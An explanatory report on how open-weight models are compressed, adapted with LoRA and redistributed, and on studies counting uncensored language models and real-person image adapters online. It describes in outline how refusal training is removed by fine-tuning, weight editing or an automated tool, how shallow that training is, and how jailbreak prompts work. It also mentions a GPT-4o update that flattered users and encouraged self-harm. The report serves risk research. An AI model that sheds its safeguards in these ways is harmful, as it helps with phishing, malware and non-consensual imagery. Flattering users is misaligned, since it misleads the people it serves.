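# How hobbyists and students adapt and spread open AI models, and what can be controlled after release

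## How a released model is copied and adapted on a home computer

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it writes or draws. A language model has billions of them. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the running model. Others, including the American companies Meta and OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published weights, often through model repositories. These are public sites, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, for storing and downloading models. Hobbyists, students and companies download copies, compress them, train them further on their own examples and often upload the result. Any model or add-on made from another model is called a derivative.

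Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for abuse, filter requests, close an account or replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which it published as a file that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and every copy works whether or not OpenAI still approves of it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to get round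 their refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

Filters that a developer ships alongside the weights do not help much, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. A host can fix a flaw once for everyone who uses its model, but a corrected open-weight model helps only where people choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights. They add that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Open AI in the Wild* that open models lack an "undo button".

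This independence is also why people want open models. An organisation can process confidential records on its own premises, speakers of a language that the big companies neglect can train a model in it, and researchers can study the internal workings of a model such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Making the file small enough

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the computer's memory, preferably the memory of the graphics card (GPU), which does the arithmetic fastest. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta published in 2024, has about 8 billion weights. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the file is about 16 GB. The GPU maker NVIDIA recommends 33 GB of graphics memory for the 16-bit version and lists 16 GB as the minimum, which is more than many home computers have.

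The remedy is quantisation: storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits a weight takes half a byte, and 8 billion of them take about 4 GB. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the software works through the weights in small blocks, often of 32, and gives each block its own scale *s*. It then replaces every weight *w* in the block by a whole number *q* from −8 to 7, chosen so that

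w ≈ s × q

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.35 and the scale is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4, which rounds to 2. When the model runs, the computer reads it back as 0.10, a permanent error of 0.02. Each additional bit roughly halves the gap between neighbouring values, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

It is surprising how little this rounding hurts. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, made thirteen compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B with llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary machines, and put each through the same five standard tests of reasoning, knowledge, instruction-following and truthfulness. A selection, with file sizes worked out from the reductions that Kurt reports:

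| Nominal bits per weight | File size | Average of five tests | School mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 |
| 8 | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 GB | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| 4 | 4.7 GB | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| 3 (harshest setting) | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 |

The 4-bit file is somewhat larger than 4 GB because it also stores a scale for every block, and because the software keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The 5-bit version's apparent improvement on the original is probably noise, as Kurt warns. Only the harshest setting clearly reduces performance, lowering the mathematics score by nine points. The results cover only one model, and none of the five tests checks whether a compressed copy still refuses harmful requests.

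Some developers now compress their models themselves. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to work with most of their weights at 4.25 bits each. The smaller model has 20.9 billion weights, but its file is 12.8 GiB (about 13.7 GB) and it can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

### Changing a model without retraining all of it

Fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, takes far more memory than running it. Besides the weights, the computer has to hold a gradient for each weight it adjusts (the direction in which to nudge it), the running averages that steady those nudges, and the intermediate results of the calculation. University of Virginia Research Computing's *Selecting a GPU for Fine-Tuning* gives a rule of thumb that fine-tuning needs four times as much memory as the model's size. For the 16 GB model that is 64 GB, more than gaming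 graphics cards have.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it at Microsoft. A language model keeps its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* exactly as it is and trains a correction to it, which it builds from two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so the two can be added entry by entry. The person training the model chooses *r*, the rank, which limits how many independent directions the correction can have. *B* starts as all zeros, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

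A common matrix size in models of this class is 4,096 by 4,096. Such a matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning would adjust every one. At rank 16, *B* and *A* each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many as the original matrix. At 16 bits per number, the adapter takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 34 megabytes for the matrix.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that such a small correction could be enough because a model with broad prior training needs to change in only a few directions to take on a new task. Their experiments supported this for the tasks they tried. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and matrices 12,288 wide, a rank of one or two was enough. On a standard set of language-understanding tests, a smaller model averaged 89.0 with a LoRA adapter and 88.9 with full fine-tuning. Most of these tasks were narrow,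 such as classifying sentences or turning questions into database queries, so the results do not mean that an adapter will work for everything one might want to teach a model.

Training an adapter takes less memory because, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the computer keeps gradients and running averages only for the adapter's numbers. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, nearly all of which holds the frozen model.

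The frozen model can also be compressed. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, stored it at 4 bits per weight and trained a 16-bit adapter on top. During training, the computer unpacks the compressed weights as it needs them, calculates the error, and adjusts only the adapter. Fine-tuning a model of 65 billion weights had required more than 780 GB of graphics memory, and therefore a rack of expensive hardware. Their method needed less than 48 GB, which one professional card can supply. They trained a model of 33 billion weights in under twelve hours on a single consumer card. For a model of 7 billion weights, the compressed base took about 5 GB and the adapter 26 MB. Matching full fine-tuning required adapters on every layer, where earlier practice had put them on a few, but adapters are so small that there is little reason to use fewer.

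Adapting a model also costs little. *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, a page in the documentation for FinLoRA, a research project on financial language models, puts one LoRA run on four rented GPUs at 14 to 16 hours and about $15. Image models need even less. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that training an adapter to make an image generator depict a particular person takes as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes.

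### Adapters, merged models and full copies

An adapter can't be used alone because it holds only corrections to the weights of a particular base model, and it works properly only with that model. A full copy holds every weight and runs by itself, but it takes up far more storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would fill 35 TB as full copies, but 354 GB as one base model with a hundred adapters of 35 MB each. A 35 MB file is as easy to share as a few photographs.

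Merging an adapter into its base model produces a full copy of the adapted model. The computer calculates *BA*, adds it to *W* and saves the sum, and the merged model runs just as fast as the original. Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract *BA* to recover the old weights. People can also combine several adapters on one base, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for doing this. Hobbyists also use "merging" to mean blending two whole models that share the same architecture. In the simplest form, the software averages each weight in one model with the corresponding weight in the other. This takes no training, but a person can only find out whether the blend has the strengths of both models by trying it.

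These operations can be applied on top of one another. A downloaded file may be a quantised copy of a blend of two fine-tuned models, both derived from the work of a company that doesn't know who made the changes. Casper and colleagues observe that an open-weight model's supply chain often includes many parties in several countries, and that when the model causes harm, it is difficult to say which of them should be held responsible.

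### Refusal training and what lies under it

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives, often even when the result is harmful. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the raw pretrained version of Llama 2 7B, an earlier model from Meta, and got harmful output 68.6% of the time. The chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, produced no harmful output.

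After pretraining, developers teach a model to refuse some requests by training it on examples of proper refusals, or by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. This changes how the model responds but mostly doesn't change what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes developers training models to resist misuse even when the models have potentially dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that such knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Some developers therefore also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, as OpenAI did with hazardous biology for gpt-oss.

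Qi and colleagues compared the chat version's predictions with the raw version's at each position in an answer, and found the differences heavily concentrated in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words). The chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of the test cases. When the researchers started the raw model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful output dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, so the phrase alone had nearly the same effect as safety training. They called this reliance on the first few tokens shallow safety alignment, and attributed it to training methods that don't specify how far into an answer the changes should extend.

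Qi and colleagues made their measurements on Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which are now old models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current language models as shallow, but it relies on Qi and colleagues for this claim and adds no recent measurements.

Anyone who has a model's weights can weaken its refusal training by training the model further or editing the weights directly. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, a very short run of further training raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident.

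### Three meanings of "jailbroken"

People use the word for three quite different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A jailbreak, in the oldest sense of the word for language models, is a prompt that tricks a model into answering what it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it works on hosted models as well as downloaded ones. Bengio and colleagues report that in developers' own tests, attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. But the host can watch for such prompts and train the next version to resist them.

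An uncensored model is a derivative whose refusal training someone has deliberately weakened or removed. Because the change is saved in the model file, the person who downloads it needs no tricks or skill to get around refusals, and one competent alteration can serve everyone who takes a copy. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of such text models.

People also train models for harmful purposes, including language models tuned for malicious tasks. An uncensored model relies on what its base model learned, so its answers on a dangerous subject may be weak or wrong. Training for a harmful purpose can add material and practice that the base model lacked. The two kinds overlap because the same training can both uncensor a model and add this material. Even so, the number of uncensored models does not measure the number of criminal tools, and a successful trick prompt does not show whether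 anyone has altered the model's file.

### From Stable Diffusion to the models of 2026

Adapting models at home first became common with image generators. Stable Diffusion, which people could download and run on their own machines, came out in 2022, and a community grew around modified versions of it. Language models followed in February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA to researchers in sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. The files leaked soon afterwards, and Meta never regained control of them. Within weeks, the smallest model was running on a phone. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, written that March, the programmer Simon Willison called this the "Stable Diffusion moment" of language models and reported a speed of one second per token on an older phone. He also wrote that LLaMA's main weakness was that it completed sentences and had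 not been trained to follow instructions.

University groups supplied that training almost at once. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its hosted models write 52,000 examples of instructions with answers. They then trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight data-centre GPUs, for less than $100. In a small blind test, five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of the OpenAI model that had written the examples 89 times. The team said they had not designed adequate safety measures. They later took down their public demonstration, partly because its content filters were not good enough, but they had already published the data and the recipe.

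Later that month, students at several universities released a model they had trained on 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports a training cost of about $300. The announcement became famous for claiming that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. That figure came from asking GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions, and the team itself called it "fun and non-scientific".

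These sums are small because Meta had already paid to train the underlying model, LLaMA. LMSYS lists 82,000 GPU-hours for training the 7-billion-weight version, more than 3,000 times the 24 GPU-hours (three hours on eight GPUs) used for Alpaca. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who helped create Alpaca, told The Stanford Daily in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of its performance came from LLaMA. The student projects made abilities that LLaMA already had easier to use, and nearly all later hobbyist work has also depended on an expensive base model that someone else paid for.

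The base models then grew larger. In July 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, which needed a server even after compression to 8 bits. Meta called it the first open model at the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and, according to Lee and colleagues, meaningfully rivalled the best models of the time. By November 2026 Tse and colleagues were writing their framework specifically for open-weight models that approach or match the frontier, and Z.AI listed a trillion-weight model among its open releases. At 4 bits, a trillion weights take 500 GB, which is more than any ordinary home computer can hold. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from people with substantial money and expertise.

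People with home computers benefit from the small models. When Llama 3.1 came out, Willison noticed that its 8- and 70-billion-weight versions scored well above the same-sized models they replaced. He expected the 8-billion-weight version to run comfortably on consumer hardware, and he had already run a 70-billion-weight model on an Apple computer with 64 GB of memory.

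## Counts of altered models in public repositories

Nobody keeps a register of altered models, so researchers count them by searching public repositories for names, tags and descriptions suggesting that someone has weakened a model's safeguards. Three groups did this for language models in 2025 and 2026 and found between 8,600 and 12,200 on Hugging Face. Two more groups counted image models made to reproduce a real person's likeness and found about 34,000 on a single site, Civitai. These counts depend heavily on how each group searched, and they mean little without the total number of models in the repositories.

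### The 10a Labs census

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This turned up 17,727 candidate repositories. On Hugging Face, a repository is a page that holds a model, several versions of a model, or a dataset. 10a Labs had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the candidates. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false hits and put the other 12,360, which date from January 2024 to early March 2026, into four groups:

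| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 |

A producer makes an original by weakening a model's refusal training. A redistributor compresses the finished model, usually by quantisation, and uploads it in a format that runs on home computers. Each original has an average of 2.4 redistributions, but the number varies widely. Other people repackaged one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each on average. Without that producer, the overall average falls below two.

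GPT-5 reviewed the candidates once, and nobody at 10a Labs checked its decisions against a human reader's. The company acknowledges this and gives no error rate. GPT-5 therefore probably included some ordinary models in the 12,360 and rejected some uncensored ones.

The people who make uncensored models are mostly not the ones who redistribute them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users in 2025, so the producers counted were fewer than one in 10,000 users. Of these producers, 61% published only one model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all the uncensored models, not counting redistributed copies.

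Redistribution is far more concentrated. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest published 36%. The largest takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussion threads. The second looks for models whose names or descriptions contain words associated with uncensoring. The third compresses models of every kind, and only 364 of its more than 26,000 were uncensored. The third account's owner claims to belong to the team behind the largest, so the three accounts may be two operations.

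Because different people produce and repackage altered models, copies stay online under other accounts if a producer deletes the original. Companies also draw on this network of producers and redistributors. One commercial AI service paid a hobbyist producer for a custom uncensored model, and community redistributors then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

### An automated tool and a jump in output

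Until a free program automated the job in late 2025, uncensoring a model took some knowledge of its internal workings. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the program's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it, when the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. The program accounted for 55.5% of the originals in November 2025, its first month, and 54% in early 2026.

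The tool does not seem to explain the whole increase. If it produced 54% of the 338 originals a month, other methods still account for about 155 a month, well above the earlier 89. But some of those 155 may also have come from the tool, because 21% of originals in the whole census carry no sign of how they were made, and for another 17% the general technique is known but the tool is not.

People who used the tool also published more models each, an average of 4.6, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned models on examples with the refusals taken out. Just under half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods. One account applied the tool to 72 families of base models in 79 days.

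Producers mostly modify whatever base models are popular. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the Chinese-based repositories. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide use and sees no sign that producers prefer models because they are Chinese. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on home hardware, make up 41% of all entries.

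### Applications and ease of installation

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that uses uncensored models. Out of 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that build in such a model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. Most of the applications have a small following. All 1,643 together have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, for an average of about seven each. More than a third of those stars belong to 109 applications that use one producer's models.

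Programmers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growing supply of models probably did not cause this increase, because the number of applications began to rise sharply in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool multiplied the number of models. 10a Labs links the rise to a popular free program that fetches a model from its own catalogue and runs it after a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that program, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications use one family of uncensored models, which the program's catalogue includes by default.

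The explanation is plausible, because someone writing a chatbot wants a model that installs in one step and has little use for thousands of uploads that still need converting. But the evidence is mainly that two trends rose together, and much else changed during 2025, including how easily people could write software with AI help. The census also ended about four months after the tool came out, which may be too early to see many applications built on the new models. Because 10a Labs searched GitHub partly by model name, it was more likely to find software that uses well-known model families.

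10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning software designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed all the others as ambiguous and none as harmless, although some 260 of the applications process documents, so the scheme seems to have had no category for harmless software. The labels also came from an AI classifier that nobody checked.

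Human reviewers found a much lower rate in a smaller set. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), two security professionals spent seven days reading through 1,045 GitHub repositories. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them, or 6%, to be built for malicious services. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that the researchers classed as "not safe for work", a label that covered dark and self-harm themes as well as erotic ones. Because the two groups used different definitions, and the rate moves from 6% to 25% with the definition, it is a weak basis for estimating how much of this software does harm.

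### Whether the altered models comply

By September 2025, Sokhansanj had found 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, from 1,303 accounts, whose names, tags or descriptions contained words associated with removing safeguards (*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2025). A model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse requests, so Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the models. A script picked them to cover the main families and sizes, favouring large and recent ones. Sokhansanj gave the same 50 unsafe requests to these models and to five unmodified ones. GPT-5 graded the answers, counting a partial answer as compliance.

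The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. An earlier preprint, which 10a Labs quotes, gave 74.1% for the modified models. For harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests to write biased or discriminatory text. Size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as much larger ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the alterations had not obviously broken the models.

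The grading is the most reliable part of this test. Sokhansanj also graded 300 of the answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. The choice of models is weaker. A script picked the twenty models, which are not a random sample of the 8,608, and the modified and unmodified groups do not show the same models before and after modification. One unmodified model complied with 39% of the requests, which raised its group's average; the other four averaged about 14%.

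The compliance rate also depends on the choice of requests. Sokhansanj based more than half of them on European or Chinese regulations, and some are unsafe only under one government's rules, such as a request for a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's record. The rate measures whether a model tries to answer, not whether the answer is right.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave 55 harmful requests to 84 models they had identified as uncensored and to 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of the requests without refusing, and the ordinary ones answered 23.1%. This grading was cruder, since the software only looked for any of 227 stock refusal phrases. But the uncensored models also scored higher when GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, averaging 4.2 compared with 1.9 for the ordinary ones.

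Lin and colleagues also compared altered models with the models they came from, sampling twelve for each method of alteration:

| Method | Answered without refusing, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

The merged and compressed models start with high answer rates because their makers mostly worked from models that were already uncensored. The last row is the most relevant to the counts because most repositories in the 10a Labs census hold compressed copies. Compression barely changed how often a model answered, so a compressed copy of an uncensored model is about as uncensored as the original. The table covers twelve models per method, which is too few for small differences to mean much.

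### Counting by descent

A search for telltale words depends on what uploaders choose to write. Lin and colleagues tried to get around this limit by tracing how models descend from one another, since even a sparse description often names the base model and sometimes the training data. They built a network that links models and datasets through fine-tuning, merging, compression and copying. If someone fine-tuned an uncensored model on a dataset full of harmful answers, the result is probably uncensored too, whatever its name.

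A neural network trained on 2,436 labelled models, half of them uncensored, inferred the status of the rest from each model's description and its neighbours. As of July 2025, it labelled 11,598 of 17,104 candidates as uncensored. In tests on the labelled models, it was right 98.9% of the time. Searching the same models' descriptions for telltale words was right only 74.2% of the time, so counts that rely on words alone may be unreliable.

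The comparison probably overstates how well the neural network performs. The uncensored models in the test came from a directory of such models or were openly tagged "uncensored", while the ordinary ones came from companies and other established organisations, so the test included few doubtful cases. Also, 15,732 of the 17,104 candidates came from a search for words such as "uncensored". The method could therefore remove false hits from a word search, but it had little chance of finding altered models whose makers had described them discreetly.

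Lin and colleagues also use a broader definition than 10a Labs and Sokhansanj, who set out to count deliberately altered models. Lin and colleagues count any language model without proper safeguards, including base models that nobody trained to refuse. The most downloaded entry on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral.

| Count | Latest data | Models counted | Compressed copies among them | Main way of deciding |
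|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | Links between models |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | about 4,600 | Words and filtering rules |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 | GPT-5 |

The three totals are of the same order of magnitude, but they do not closely confirm one another. Lin and colleagues count models from 2022 onward, while 10a Labs starts in 2024. Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which brings in interactive fiction models whose makers may not have altered the refusal training. All three groups found that compressed copies make up more than half of the models they counted.

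Word searches also miss models because the descriptions on Hugging Face are poor. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one missing or incorrect entry in an important field. All three counts would probably miss an uncensored model if its producer gave it a neutral name and left the description blank.

The number of repositories can differ from the number of distinct models, because several people may upload the same weights and one repository may hold a dozen compressed versions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Judging by their descriptions and metadata, models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble one another more than they resemble the parent. This would be expected if many people apply the same recipes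 to the same base models, and it suggests that many of the fine-tuned models differ little from each other.

### What downloads measure

Downloads are even more concentrated than uploads. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories. The top five accounts received 60.6% of those downloads, and the top 20 received 85.8%.

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and someone who rents a new machine every day may download the same file every day. Software also inflates the counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) points out that one widely used program for running models downloads an old, small model whenever its developers' automatic tests run. The counts can also miss users, because someone can download a model once and pass it on to a hundred others without those copies being recorded.

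It is also unclear which versions people download. Sokhansanj found that quantised (compressed) models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, and concluded that people mostly want full-size files that they can modify further. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's finding that the most popular account received 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total, because 10a Labs ranks that account first among redistributors and describes its work as compressing models. Sokhansanj identified compressed models by their repository labels and counted unlabelled models as full-size, which may explain at least part of the discrepancy. The 10.1% figure is therefore poor evidence that people ignore compressed copies.

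### Adapters that copy a real person

The most studied derivatives of image generators are adapters that enable the generator to depict one particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", up to the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four-fifths were also tagged as LoRA adapters. Some of the people depicted are hardly famous, including one who had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

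The figures of 20 pictures and 15 minutes for making such an adapter come from uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials. Hawkins and colleagues did not train one themselves, but the number of adapters available suggests that many people succeed in making them. At least one celebrity model had been uploaded by each of 2,804 accounts. As with uncensored language models, about half of these accounts had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975.

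Hawkins and colleagues manually reviewed 15,349 models derived from Stable Diffusion or from Flux, an image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. About 2,080 were made to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names. On Civitai, models of women received 98% of the downloads in this group. The researchers left out models with few downloads, so the sample represents what people use better than what they upload.

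Flux seems to have increased the supply of models of real people. Uploads of celebrity models jumped the month it was released, and by December 2024, 44.3% of the Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted real people. Models of identifiable people made up 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports almost the same total. In January 2025, 33,804 of the 221,304 adapters on Civitai (15.27%) carried the site's "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people. The two studies are not independent, because both rely on labels from the same site at nearly the same time, and both would miss any model without a label.

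Wagner and Cetinic also estimated how many people the adapters depicted. They used three language models to identify the person from each adapter's name and tags, and kept a result only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 different people, most often actors. Among women, the second most common group was performers in pornography. The true total is probably higher, because the language models could identify only people with some public record.

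These counts do not show how many people use the adapters to make non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent). Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to mention that use. Even so, 14.5% of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", and 14 of the 100 most downloaded depicted performers in pornography. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the adapters produce. Civitai has since banned models of real people.

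### The share of the whole

Hugging Face held 2.43 million public models in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research. The counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page has since passed 3.19 million. The 10a Labs census, which ended in March, counted 12,182 uncensored models, equal to about 0.5% of the January total. The originals alone equal 0.14% of that total.

The share is higher among new uploads. Uploads of uncensored models peaked in early 2026 at between 879 and 1,077 a month, including redistributions. Hugging Face as a whole grew by about 75,000 models a month between January and August, so by these figures uncensored models made up a little over 1% of the growth.

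Both percentages use a very broad total, which includes speech recognisers, text classifiers and many other models that have no refusal training to remove. A closer comparison is with other derivatives of the same base models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. 10a Labs' percentages imply that about 3,800 of the uncensored repositories derive from Qwen. So about 2.5% of Qwen derivatives are openly uncensored, or about 3% after subtracting those added after the census ended.

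People produce and repackage uncensored models much as they do other models on Hugging Face. Those who repackage uncensored models often repackage ordinary ones too, with the same software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt the big developers' models for other users, and finds that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from the original. In the Hugging Face report, the third-largest source of derivatives is a community account that publishes quantised models and versions ready for fine-tuning.

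Many model repositories of all kinds have hardly any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, and these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Sokhansanj reports 43.1 million downloads for uncensored models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. Downloads of uncensored models are a small part of the traffic on Hugging Face, but they average about 5,000 per repository.

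Such findings are easy to misread without a denominator. The summary of a news report, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026), reports that researchers found "the majority of its models" would generate non-consensual deepfakes. This cannot be true of Hugging Face as a whole, because only about 50,000 of its 1.2 million models generated images from text when Hawkins and colleagues wrote. The finding presumably applies to a narrower group of image models.

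Counts of altered models depend on the search terms. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating removed safeguards. That is about half the 10a Labs total from four months earlier. The July count covers only models with certain tags, while 10a Labs searched more broadly and then used GPT-5 to sort the results, so the lower figure does not show a decline.

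These figures all exclude models that people keep on their own computers or share privately. Hawkins and colleagues expect the most harmful image models to circulate in closed groups. 10a Labs also did not search the Chinese repositories. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the models they had found on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them (33%).

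## What hobbyists and students say and do

Repository counts show what people upload but not why, and they reveal little about the many people who only download and run models. Much of what researchers know about motives comes from Lee and colleagues, who studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running and modifying open models on personal machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023, soon after the LLaMA leak, to January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. Not all of the forum's members are hobbyists. They range from casual users to people who work in the industry, and some sell customised models to businesses.

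There were too many posts to read closely, so the researchers used software to sort them into 56 topics. They then took the most-commented posts from 23 of those topics, plus some that fitted no topic. The paper describes this sample both as 134 posts with 2,270 comments and as 124 posts with 14,813 comments. The 2,270 comments are presumably those that were labelled by theme. One researcher did all the labelling and discussed it with the others. The 5,647 people who wrote in the sampled threads were about 9% of everyone who had commented on the forum, and at least half of them wrote only one comment there.

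### Why people run their own models

To find out what draws people to open models or puts them off, Lee and colleagues used 55 of the posts. These are some of the themes they labelled most often, along with smaller ones that bear on control and censorship:

| Theme | Times labelled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools and experimenting | 284 | A program that sorts a news feed by its owner's interests |
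| Cost | 144 | No fees once someone owns the hardware |
| Privacy | 129 | Keeping company code off other people's servers |
| Role-play | 42 | Erotic or romantic fiction written with a model |
| Censorship | 34 | Objections to models that refuse requests |
| Independence from companies | 28 | Not depending on a single supplier |
| Reliability and transparency | 28 | Avoiding updates that break a working program |
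| Offline use | 18 | Programming help without an internet connection |

Complaints about censorship are a small part of the total. But the sample covers only a few busy discussions, so it can't be read as a poll of the forum. The forum had 363 posts about models for writing stories, and only one is in the sample.

Members who cared about reliability wanted a model that stays the same. One early ChatGPT user complained that the company's updates had repeatedly broken working prompts. These users see the permanence of a downloaded copy, which worries developers, as a reason to download the model.

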